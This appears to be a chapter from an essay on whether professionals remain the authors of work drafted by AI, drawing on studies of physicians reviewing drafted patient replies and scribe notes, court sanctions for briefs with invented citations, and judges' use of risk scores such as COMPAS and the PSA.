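In a simulation study published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit 18 drafted replies, four of which contained significant errors. One draft misnamed a drug, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

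PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the errors on average. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35 and 45 per cent sent each faulty draft unchanged. These figures imply that at least four doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use.

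Four errors are too few to show whether omissions are harder to catch than other errors. Fifteen doctors missed the child's ketoacidosis, but most also missed the wrong drug name, which was on the page. It is also unclear how many of these doctors would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. Medical Economics reports that the researchers suspected that the good drafts made doctors less vigilant, since most of the 18 drafts contained nothing dangerous.

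In 2023, when the technology was new, Chen, Guevara and colleagues studied how AI drafts change what doctors write (*The effect of using a large language model*, 2024). They asked six cancer specialists in Boston to answer messages from invented patients, first by writing their own replies and then by editing drafts by GPT-4. The table includes a measure of how much different doctors' replies to the same message agreed in content, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

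| | Doctor's own reply | GPT-4's draft | Draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 34 words | 169 words | 160 words |
| Agreement between doctors | 0.10 | – | 0.52 |

The drafts contained more patient education, self-care advice and guidance on what to do if things got worse than the replies doctors wrote unaided. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to describe what the doctor would do next. Even after doctors edited them, the drafts remained much closer in content to the originals than to the unaided replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been adopting the model's assessment, not just using the model to phrase their own.

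Some of this convergence is harmless, since two people who edit the same text usually end up with similar texts. It may even help patients. An agreement of 0.10 means that what a reply covered depended mostly on which doctor wrote it, and a doctor who answers in 34 words may leave out useful advice because she is busy.

The smaller number of instructions to come in is more serious. Doctors have a threshold for how ill a patient must be before they want to see her, much like the one behind the radiologist's flag, and it can shift even if nobody writes anything false. In 11 of 156 assessments, the doctors judged that an unedited draft could cause severe harm, and in one that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it.

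In ordinary practice, doctors reject many drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4 per cent of drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* found higher use at a hospital where staff do not work in English. Clinicians there started from the draft for 58 per cent of messages. When they kept more than a tenth of a draft, they kept about 86 per cent of it on average. They wrote faster from these drafts but spent longer reading before acting, so they saved no time overall.

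This pattern is reassuring about obviously unsuitable drafts, which doctors throw away, but less so about drafts that look suitable and are wrong, like the polite reply about a stomach bug.

Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with what physicians wrote in 146,000 portal conversations. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often ran too long and skipped follow-up questions. A reply about a sore leg can seem complete without asking whether the calf is swollen, and a doctor who doesn't think to ask will not find out.

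Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing their source. Drafts from the medical records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from a hospital's own system using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.39. The clinicians also expected the higher-rated drafts to need less editing. The study did not establish whether any of the drafts were safe to send, or whether doctors who get used to good drafts still catch the occasional bad one.

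### Notes from AI scribes

In the fullest recent audit of scribe drafts, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts for mistakes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18 per cent of those drafts left out something the physician would have included, and 11.5 per cent contained something the scribe had made up. Another 9.3 per cent misused something people had really said, for example by recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

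Most of the mistakes were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3 per cent) contained a mistake that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. A third left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. If the assessed drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a mistake this serious.

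The figure for omissions is probably too low. Physicians could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing, and they assessed the typical draft almost four hours after the visit. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* also found omissions in all six scribes it compared.

But doctors do notice many omissions. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors added 18,140 words to 248 drafts and deleted 2,274. Some of the additions may have been findings that nobody said aloud, such as what a doctor felt when pressing on the patient's abdomen.

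Many edits also show that a doctor was thinking about the patient, not just the wording. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Forty per cent of the edits involved tests or procedures and 26 per cent a diagnosis. In one example, a clinician changed "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy", a more specific, hard-to-treat condition. In another, "due to" became "likely due to", which leaves the next doctor free to consider other causes. Only about 4 per cent of the edits changed how certain a statement was. Guo and colleagues chose notes that clinicians had edited, so their results don't show how often clinicians read a draft carefully, or at all.

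At Davis, physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 14.9 per cent of notes untouched. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026), who works for a medical billing company, treats the untouched notes as a sign that vigilance is slipping. But 68 per cent of the assessed drafts raised no concerns, so a physician who checked every draft carefully could have left far more than 14.9 per cent unchanged. Edits are not reliable evidence of vigilance either, since Biro's doctors often edited a draft and missed the dangerous part.

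The differences between physicians are more striking. One changed 1.9 per cent of the words on average and another changed 69.3 per cent. Differences in draft quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the heaviest editor may simply have disliked the scribe's style.

### How long checking takes

Reviewing a draft properly can take as long as writing it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), a tiny pilot, three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They changed only 8.3 per cent of the content and found nothing dangerous, but they felt obliged to check everything, which took about as long as writing the reports themselves would have taken.

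Larger studies of scribes find modest time savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* reports that doctors using the Nabla scribe cut an estimated 41 seconds from their documentation time, while doctors without a scribe cut 18 seconds. In a non-randomized study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, with no loss of quality in the notes.

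*Beyond Time Saved*, an overview from October 2026, concludes that scribes reduce documentation work, but by amounts that vary widely between settings, and that the studies are generally weak. Small savings are mildly reassuring about authorship, because we would expect them if doctors were still reading and correcting most of what they sign.

Doctors seem to value scribes for more than the time they save. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that doctors who used a scribe in the randomised trial found their work considerably less demanding than those who didn't. Part of the relief may come from no longer having to compose the note. Bala remarks that writing a note makes a doctor think through the visit, so a scribe may also remove some of that thinking, though none of these studies measured this.

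### What a signature shows

Walton's example of authorship is a physician who corrects a scribe's draft before signing it. The evidence supports much of the example. She was present at the visit, she can form her own view before the draft exists, and the edits that Guo and colleagues collected are the kind she would make. But Walton assumes that she checks the draft. The example shows that a doctor who checks her notes is their author, but it is little evidence of how many doctors with a scribe check theirs.

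Walton also claims that the doctor verifies each note "however fast she signs", but this can't be true at every speed. The emergency department study estimated that reading all 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. A doctor who signs after five seconds has accepted the note without verifying it. Walton himself expects such lapses to become more common as systems improve.

The professional standards Walton relies on require the note to be accurate and complete, but two good doctors could disagree about whether a passing remark about tiredness belongs in it. When the draft leaves the remark out, the doctor is the author of that choice only if she realises there was a choice to make.

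Nair's *Who Is the Author of a Clinical Note?* describes a study of 23,630 hospital notes in which physicians had typed only about 18 per cent of the text. They had copied nearly half from earlier notes, and the records software had filled in the rest. AI scribes should therefore not be compared with a past in which doctors wrote every word. A doctor who carefully corrects a scribe's draft may be more of an author than one who pastes in a paragraph from an earlier note without reading it.

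The signature is a good way to identify who must answer for the note. US Medicare rules require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, explains that the signature identifies the responsible physician whether or not AI helped write the note. In the American Medical Association's *Using health AI in the exam room*, a doctor tells colleagues that whoever signs carries "100% of the responsibility". But the association also demands that the law divide liability for AI mistakes, which suggests it thinks the signer should not bear all the responsibility.

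But a signature is poor evidence of what the doctor did before signing. The University of California, San Diego adds a line to drafted messages telling patients that software generated part of the text and that the named physician "reviewed and edited" it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* Biro's doctors left more than a third of the faulty replies unedited, so that line would have been false on those replies.

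There is no responsibility gap when a doctor misses the signs of ketoacidosis in a parent's message. She had the message and the training to understand it, so she is answerable for the reply and probably to blame for it. The case is similar when the AI scribe leaves the weight loss out of the note, because the doctor heard the patient mention it.

A reply that shifts the balance between treatment at home and a clinic visit is harder to judge. Suppose a cancer patient writes that she has felt sick for two days. Without the AI draft, the doctor would have written one line asking her to come in tomorrow. The draft instead gives 160 words of sensible advice about fluids and food, and suggests calling if things get worse. Either reply could be acceptable. The doctor reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and sends it. If the patient later asks why she wasn't seen sooner, the doctor owes her an answer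 but may have only reasons that came from the draft.

The doctor is still better placed than Susan, the recruiter who could not see how her tool weighed experience against skill. The doctor could see all of the advice and could have replaced it with her own in a few seconds. She only lacked a reason to consider, before reading the draft, what she wanted the patient to do.

Someone else might have asked that question for her. Hospitals can change the model's instructions, and in the New York study such changes raised the use of drafts from 12 to 20 per cent. The increase means that staff found more drafts worth using, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the hospital had decided how ill a patient should be before a draft asks them to come in.

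## A lawyer and a brief with invented cases

Few patients read a doctor's note closely, but other lawyers have good reason to read a lawyer's brief that way. In June 2025, Steven Feldman, a lawyer who practised alone, filed a brief asking a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark claim against his client, Affable Avenue. Two days later, Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him about the brief. At least 13 of the cases it cited did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman had quoted from them.

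### Three rounds of AI review

According to Judge Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Feldman then told MacMull that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription, and asked MacMull to check a new draft. After MacMull refused, Feldman falsely claimed that he had already told the court about the errors, so MacMull told the court himself.

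When Failla ordered him to explain, Feldman compared himself to the scribes of ancient Assyria and misquoted a well-known decision about fake citations. While waiting for a hearing, he filed another brief that cited a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. He had meant to cite a real New York case with a similar name, which he had cited correctly earlier in the lawsuit.

Feldman testified at the hearing about how he had prepared the first brief. He found cases through Google and ran some of his arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features. He then used a citation checker from Paxton AI and ran the brief through AI once more. He never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors, but Failla did not believe this and concluded that AI had made up the cases. When she said that a quarter of his cases were invented, he corrected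 the figure to 14 of the 60 he had cited.

A clean result from three rounds of review is useful only if the tool can detect the error in question. Feldman had already told MacMull that his tools did not verify citations in the format used by Westlaw, the main American legal database. He also admitted that he could have used Westlaw for free at a bar association library, but said he didn't have time.

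On 5 February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. She said she had no objection to lawyers using AI, and that she took this extraordinary step mainly because Feldman kept filing false citations after she had warned him.

On 9 October she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work exposing the errors. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, and Failla cut his fees by 10 per cent, largely because Feldman had limited means. At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, those figures imply about 73 hours of work, including time spent preparing the fee claim. The article argues that such awards give opponents a financial incentive to look for invented cases. MacMull had less reason than an opponent to look, because his own client also wanted the claim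 dismissed.

### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to an American federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. The lawyer must make this inquiry even if they did not write the document, but the arguments need not be correct.

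In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York said that inquiry requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist and are valid. Failla held that Feldman would have broken the rule even if his whole story were true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

A lawyer can ask an assistant or a program to help check a brief, but cannot hand over the duty to check it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case under a similar state rule, a senior partner blamed false quotations in his brief on a paralegal's oversight. Krebs (2026), in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*, reports that the court fined him $2,500 anyway. In a Pennsylvania case, a lawyer named Rajan complained that the judge's order on AI had not clearly required "human verification only". The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your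 Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026) quotes Judge Kai Scott's reply that a lawyer's duties "do not disappear" when he outsources his labour to AI. Similarly, *Responsible Legal Augmentation* reads a 2025 English High Court judgment as allowing lawyers to use AI only if they verify its output independently.

Courts differ on what the lawyer must have known. Scott asked only whether Rajan should have known that his citations were wrong. Failla had to find bad faith because she had raised the question of sanctions herself. She based that finding partly on conscious avoidance, which means knowing that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. Both approaches fit the philosophers' knowledge condition, because Rajan and Feldman could easily have checked their citations.

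Affable had no part in choosing the citations, but the law binds clients to what their lawyers do. It is like the shop manager who bears the consequences of a clerk's mistake, except that Affable had hired Feldman to protect it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable could now sue Feldman for malpractice. But if he has trouble paying MacMull's fees and has no insurance, Affable may recover little from him.

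### Five lawyers and two briefs

When several lawyers sign a filing, each may assume that another has checked it. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, five lawyers all signed two briefs that contained false quotations and citations.

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Sanctioned |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth | Drafted most of the text, using AI, and did not check the citations | Yes |
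| Christopher Joe | Led the case and never looked at either brief | Yes |
| Kenneth Kula | Worked on a different brief | Yes |
| David Cooper | Local counsel; read both briefs on the day they were due, but checked no citations | Yes |
| Michael Doell | Drafted early versions of some sections of one brief | No |

The court found that all five had broken Rule 11, released Doell from further sanctions, and punished the others in proportion to their roles. The sanctions totaled $12,000 (Mealey's, *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors*, 2026). Seth said that his mother and aunt had both been in hospital at the time and later died, but he accepted that this did not excuse him.

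Most people would blame Seth more than Cooper, and the court's approach allows for this while still holding Cooper responsible. Each lawyer also answers for his own signature, so he cannot excuse himself by blaming the other four, as can happen when many people share responsibility.

Other judges have treated local counsel differently. Keckley (2026) reports that in a November order, a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach but imposed $3,000 in sanctions on only two. The third, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge in Mississippi criticised local counsel for serving as a "rubberstamp" in a case where lawyers on both sides had cited invented cases.

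Courts can also hold a law firm responsible for what its lawyers file. In *Leiske*, the partner's firm escaped sanctions because it had a clear policy on AI, as Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) explains. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) describes an Alabama firm that fared worse. It paid for an AI tool and encouraged its lawyers to use it, but could not show the judge how it had enforced any policy on responsible use.

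None of these courts had difficulty finding someone to hold accountable. Feldman was also answerable, and Failla spent much of the hearing asking him for an explanation. He was still the right person to ask, even though she believed only one of his explanations, that AI had invented cases.

Failla names the tools Feldman used but does not blame the companies that make them. This seems fair, because a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. A radiologist who wants to know the threshold behind an AI flag may have no way to find it, so doctors have a better argument than lawyers do for making vendors share the liability.

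### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. In June 2026 it contained about 1,600 cases from 35 countries. Vaquill AI, a legal software company, counted 2,184 in the version of 10 October, 1,492 of them from the United States.

The list is crowd-sourced, so part of its growth may come from more people sending in examples, and the large American share may partly reflect who contributes. Charlotin includes only matters that reached a court decision, and he says the total number of fake citations must be higher. The list covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, so the share that contain invented material can't be calculated.

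Some errors never reach the list because nobody notices them. In a dispute involving the company IBSpot.com, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where a quotation was inaccurate, a case came from the wrong jurisdiction, or a case did not support the point. The other side's lawyers had flagged one false quotation.

An invented case is the easiest of these errors to find, but the Kansas briefs also contained subtler ones. Lexos wanted to stop the court from excluding an expert who had used an incomplete definition of a patent term. Seth's brief cited a real decision as support, but in that decision the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of expert evidence based on a wrong definition. A search would have found the case, but only someone who read it would have noticed that it supported the other side. Such errors can also remain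 after a brief is corrected. In *Leiske*, the partner's corrected brief removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

### What checking costs

If lawyers have to read every case an AI tool cites, the tool may not save them much time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that any gain in efficiency will be matched by a greater need to check by hand, so the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, he says this checking is needed because AI models do not understand whether what they produce is true and are too opaque for a lawyer to see how they reached an answer. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, so they have to verify all of it. He also hypothesises that mistakes cost clients more as lawyers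 come to trust AI more.

Tools built for lawyers reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested leading legal research tools, which search real legal documents before answering. The later published version found that they still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those tests are now old, and current tools may do better.

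Better tools would not necessarily make it safe to check only a sample. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model what a reviewer learns from checking part of a long document and finding no errors. They conclude that a clean result is weaker evidence when the document is longer, and especially when errors are rare.

Suppose a tool produces briefs that each cite 60 cases, and half of the briefs contain invented cases. A lawyer checks ten cases at random in her brief, and all ten are real. If each bad brief contains 14 inventions, as Feldman's did, the check lowers the chance that her brief is bad from 50 per cent to about 5. If each bad brief contains only one invention, the chance falls only to about 45 per cent. A better tool might also produce fewer bad briefs, but if each bad brief contained only one invention, the lawyer would still learn very little from ten checks.

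The American Bar Association (ABA) allows lawyers to check a tool's output less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that most lawyers have no such evidence. A tool might be good at quoting but bad at judging whether a case supports an argument, and it might change from month to month. A lawyer who can't test it has to verify everything or take a serious risk.

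*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply to Yuvaraj on the Canadian legal website Slaw, denies that there is a paradox. It argues that lawyers already verify the work of juniors, experts and partners, so checking is part of the job with or without AI. A decent first draft, it says, still saves time because editing is faster than writing from scratch. The reply also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes.

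The first of these points is a good one, as some hypothetical figures show. Suppose a brief takes 30 hours without AI: 8 to find the cases, 12 to read them and 10 to write. With AI, the lawyer has a draft after an hour, spends the same 12 hours reading and edits for 5. That makes 18 hours, a saving of 12. The reading doesn't reduce the saving, because she would have done it anyway. If each invented case takes an hour to confirm and replace, two of them reduce the saving to 10 hours, and 14 make the brief take two hours longer than it would without AI.

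But Slaw also claims that many litigators do not read the cases they cite, and rely instead on summaries or on citations carried over from old templates. A lawyer who used to spend 2 hours reading summaries instead of 12 reading the cases needed only 20 hours for the same brief. If she now uses AI and reads every case, she saves 2 hours, and two invented cases would cancel that saving. Yuvaraj's hypothesis may therefore hold only for lawyers who did not read the cases before.

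A practitioner who commented below the reply defended Yuvaraj. He argued that established research methods lead a lawyer to real cases, so hunting for one that does not exist is new work. He also thought that comparisons of this kind ignore lawyers' need to check for what AI leaves out.

Neither Yuvaraj nor his critic measured how long lawyers take. Court disputes over legal fees have raised the question too, but have not produced better evidence. *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan*, from the Swedish news site Realtid, describes a company that had to pay $114,663 of its opponents' legal costs and argued that their lawyers' use of AI should have lowered the bill. A federal appeals court in Denver accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, but noted that lawyers must verify the cases they cite. It upheld the full amount because the company had not shown that the hours were unreasonable.

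The effort of checking also affects whether sanctions work. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because the consequences of not checking outweigh the effort. Fines alone are too small to have this effect. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000, less than MacMull charges for two hours' work. After a clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, that lawyer had asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result unread. The risk of losing clients or facing a malpractice suit probably matters more, but it doesn't deter everyone. Rajan had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. Court records can't show how many other lawyers started checking after reading such stories.

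### An accurate brief that nobody thought through

A lawyer who files an invented citation has failed to check a fact. In Walton's terms, Feldman omitted verification. A lawyer who reads every case she cites avoids that problem, but she may still not have decided what the brief should argue.

Suppose a warehouse fires a 58-year-old worker three weeks after she reports a faulty forklift. She sues, the employer asks the court to dismiss the lawsuit, and her lawyer has AI draft the response. The employer may have fired her because it wanted someone younger or because it wanted to punish her for the report, and the facts support both explanations. A lawsuit can include both claims, but a persuasive brief usually needs a theory of the case, meaning one main account of what happened and why the client should win. The draft builds its account around her age and mentions the forklift in a paragraph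 near the end. The cases it cites are all real and support the points they are cited for. The lawyer reads each case, finds nothing wrong and signs the brief.

She has complied with Rule 11, since the arguments rest on existing law and she made a reasonable inquiry. A malpractice claim would probably fail if a competent lawyer could have chosen to emphasise age. But this lawyer didn't choose that emphasis, because she never asked which account was stronger, or whether her client cared more about compensation or about getting the forklift repaired. If the worker later asks why the brief said so little about the forklift, the lawyer owes her an explanation but may have to make up a reason.

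Like the doctor with a drafted reply, this lawyer can see the whole draft, and Zeiser might say that the lawyer can make its theory her own by endorsing it. But reading a draft closely is a poor way to discover what else she could argue. She might sincerely endorse the argument about age even though she would have preferred the other one if she had thought of leading with it. Walton's demand that somebody face the choice is more convincing here than it was for an undisputed list of support tickets, because clients pay lawyers partly to compare the ways a case could be argued.

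Cooper, the local counsel in Kansas, did almost the reverse. He read both briefs in full and understood their arguments in general terms, but he checked none of the citations, and the court punished him for that. A lawyer who checked every citation but gave no thought to the argument would not have risked sanctions under Rule 11.

Lawyers also filed unexamined arguments before they had AI. Those who reuse a template's citations often reuse its legal theory too, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests automated citation checkers, found errors in briefs written before language models existed. But a template is clearly general, so a lawyer who uses one has to consider how it fits the client. An AI draft already discusses the warehouse, the forklift and the three weeks, so it can seem as if somebody has thought about this client's case.

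The public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said they always check AI citations. They also thought it important to do their own research, because the AI's answers might be incomplete or biased. One worried that students and young lawyers who depend on AI would lose the ability to think creatively. These are opinions from a small group, and the interviews did not test whether independent research leads to better arguments.

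Sanctions may even lead lawyers to neglect a draft's legal theory. A lawyer with five hours to review a draft knows that a judge could fine her for a false quotation but not for a badly chosen theory, so she has a reason to spend all five on the citations. Certification doesn't correct this. *From Process to Evidence* observes that it indicates that a review took place but not whether the review was effective.

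Courts would also have trouble detecting the problem. The employer's lawyers would report an invented case because doing so helps them, but they have no reason to tell the judge that the worker's lawyer overlooked her best argument. The judge sees only the finished brief. The worker has a reason to complain, but she may not know that her lawyer could have argued the case differently.

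## A judge and a risk score or a drafted ruling

Giving reasons is part of a judge's office, so the judge who rules on the employer's motion has to explain the decision, while the warehouse worker's lawyer may never have to explain why she built the case around age. A doctor who prescribes the right drug without saying why has still treated the patient properly, but in Wisconsin a sentence within the legal maximum can still be a misuse of discretion if the judge did not explain it, as Justice Ann Walsh Bradley noted in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

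Legislatures and earlier decisions supply most of the standards judges apply, and a judge who sentenced people by her personal values would be doing the job badly. Zeiser's idea that a decision should express the values of the person who makes it therefore needs some adjustment in court. But the law leaves a lot open. Sentences are commonly meant to deter crime, reform the offender, punish wrongdoing and protect the public from dangerous people, and no rule fixes how much each purpose should count for a particular defendant. A judge is the author of a sentence, in the sense used here, if she has worked out her own answer to what the law leaves open and can be asked to defend it.

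### The score that Eric Loomis could not inspect

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dropped charges. The judge also received a report with scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that rates offenders from one to ten on their risk of reoffending before trial, their general risk of reoffending, and their risk of reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the risk scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's history, including his history under supervision.

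Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to due process. Northpointe regards its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his criminal history, such as the 12 previous arrests, but not how much each one counted. Susan, the recruiter, had the same problem with her shortlist.

The judges and lawyers knew little more than Loomis did about how COMPAS worked. He said it treated being a man as a sign of risk, while the state said it only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its account. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the state's Supreme Court had repeatedly questioned both sides about the tool and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to explain it in a brief, but the court turned the offer down over her objection.

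The court upheld the sentence anyway. Bradley reasoned that Loomis could correct the answers, use other evidence to dispute the scores, and see the same report as the judge. Loomis and the judge did see the same report, but that is not very reassuring, because it did not include the weights.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and may not treat them as decisive when considering whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must include warnings to judges, among them that the weights are secret, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that the scores describe groups, not individuals. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a record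 of failing supervision would score medium or high for violence even if he had never been violent.

These limits rest partly on the tool's purpose. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help prison and probation staff plan treatment and supervision. It estimates the chance that an offender will commit another crime, not how much punishment the offender deserves. Walton's complaint about the recruiter was that nobody had asked whether the vendor's target was right for the job. Here the court did ask, and it concluded that a forecast of reoffending was a poor guide to how severe a sentence should be.

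The requirement of independent support is harder to apply. The trial judge later said that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, which had only corroborated his view, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But he said it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and even a sincere judge can't be sure what he would have decided without seeing the scores. An undecided judge who was swayed by the scores could honestly list the same other factors. Yet if judges followed the rule perfectly, it is unclear what the score would add. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to resolve this by saying that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Abrahamson made the more practical suggestion that judges discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so that a defendant could at least see why the judge had trusted it.

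### How often judges depart from a score

Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10 per cent of cases, but judges elsewhere have disagreed far more often.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, hoping to keep many low-risk, non-violent offenders out of jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff, whom the tool recommended for an alternative to jail, with very similar defendants who scored just above it. Those below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The scores clearly influenced judges, yet fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for an alternative received one.

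Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations by treating young defendants leniently. The tool gave these defendants higher scores because young people reoffend more. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Courts have traditionally regarded young people as less to blame for what they do, so these judges probably thought that other things mattered besides risk, not that the forecasts were wrong.

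This is some of the best evidence in any profession that people can reject how a tool evaluates a case, and not just its facts. Unlike the Italian and German professionals, who rejected fair and biased advice alike, Virginia's judges departed from the scores in a direction they could defend with legally recognised reasons, although the researchers inferred those reasons from the sentences the judges imposed. Racial disparities also grew in the courts where the scores had most influence, partly because judges were more willing to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

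Virginia also adopted a tool for sex offenders. It could recommend longer sentences than before only for those with high scores, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover. In interviews, many judges told them that a judge suffers more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. A judge who releases someone with a low score can point to the score if that person reoffends. If this explanation is right, the tool changed sentences partly by changing who could expect to be blamed.

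None of this measurably benefited the public. Incarceration of non-violent offenders stayed about the same, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The version they published in 2024 also reports no detectable gains in public safety. Crime may simply be hard to predict, since even the best model they could build explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

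Randomised trials have tested a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in dozens of American jurisdictions use soon after an arrest. It uses a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Each jurisdiction then converts the scores into a recommendation with its own formula, which reflects local circumstances and values. Two people with identical scores could therefore get different recommendations in different jurisdictions, and the judge who reads the recommendation may have had no part in writing the formula.

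*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge only in a random half. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The table shows the share of all cases in which the judge's decision differed from the recommendation.

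| Trial | Judge stricter | Judge more lenient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County, recommendation hidden | 9.4% | 20.7% | 30.1% |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | 7.4% | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| Utah, recommendation hidden | 52.7% | 5.0% | 57.7% |
| Utah, recommendation shown | 46.1% | 5.6% | 51.7% |

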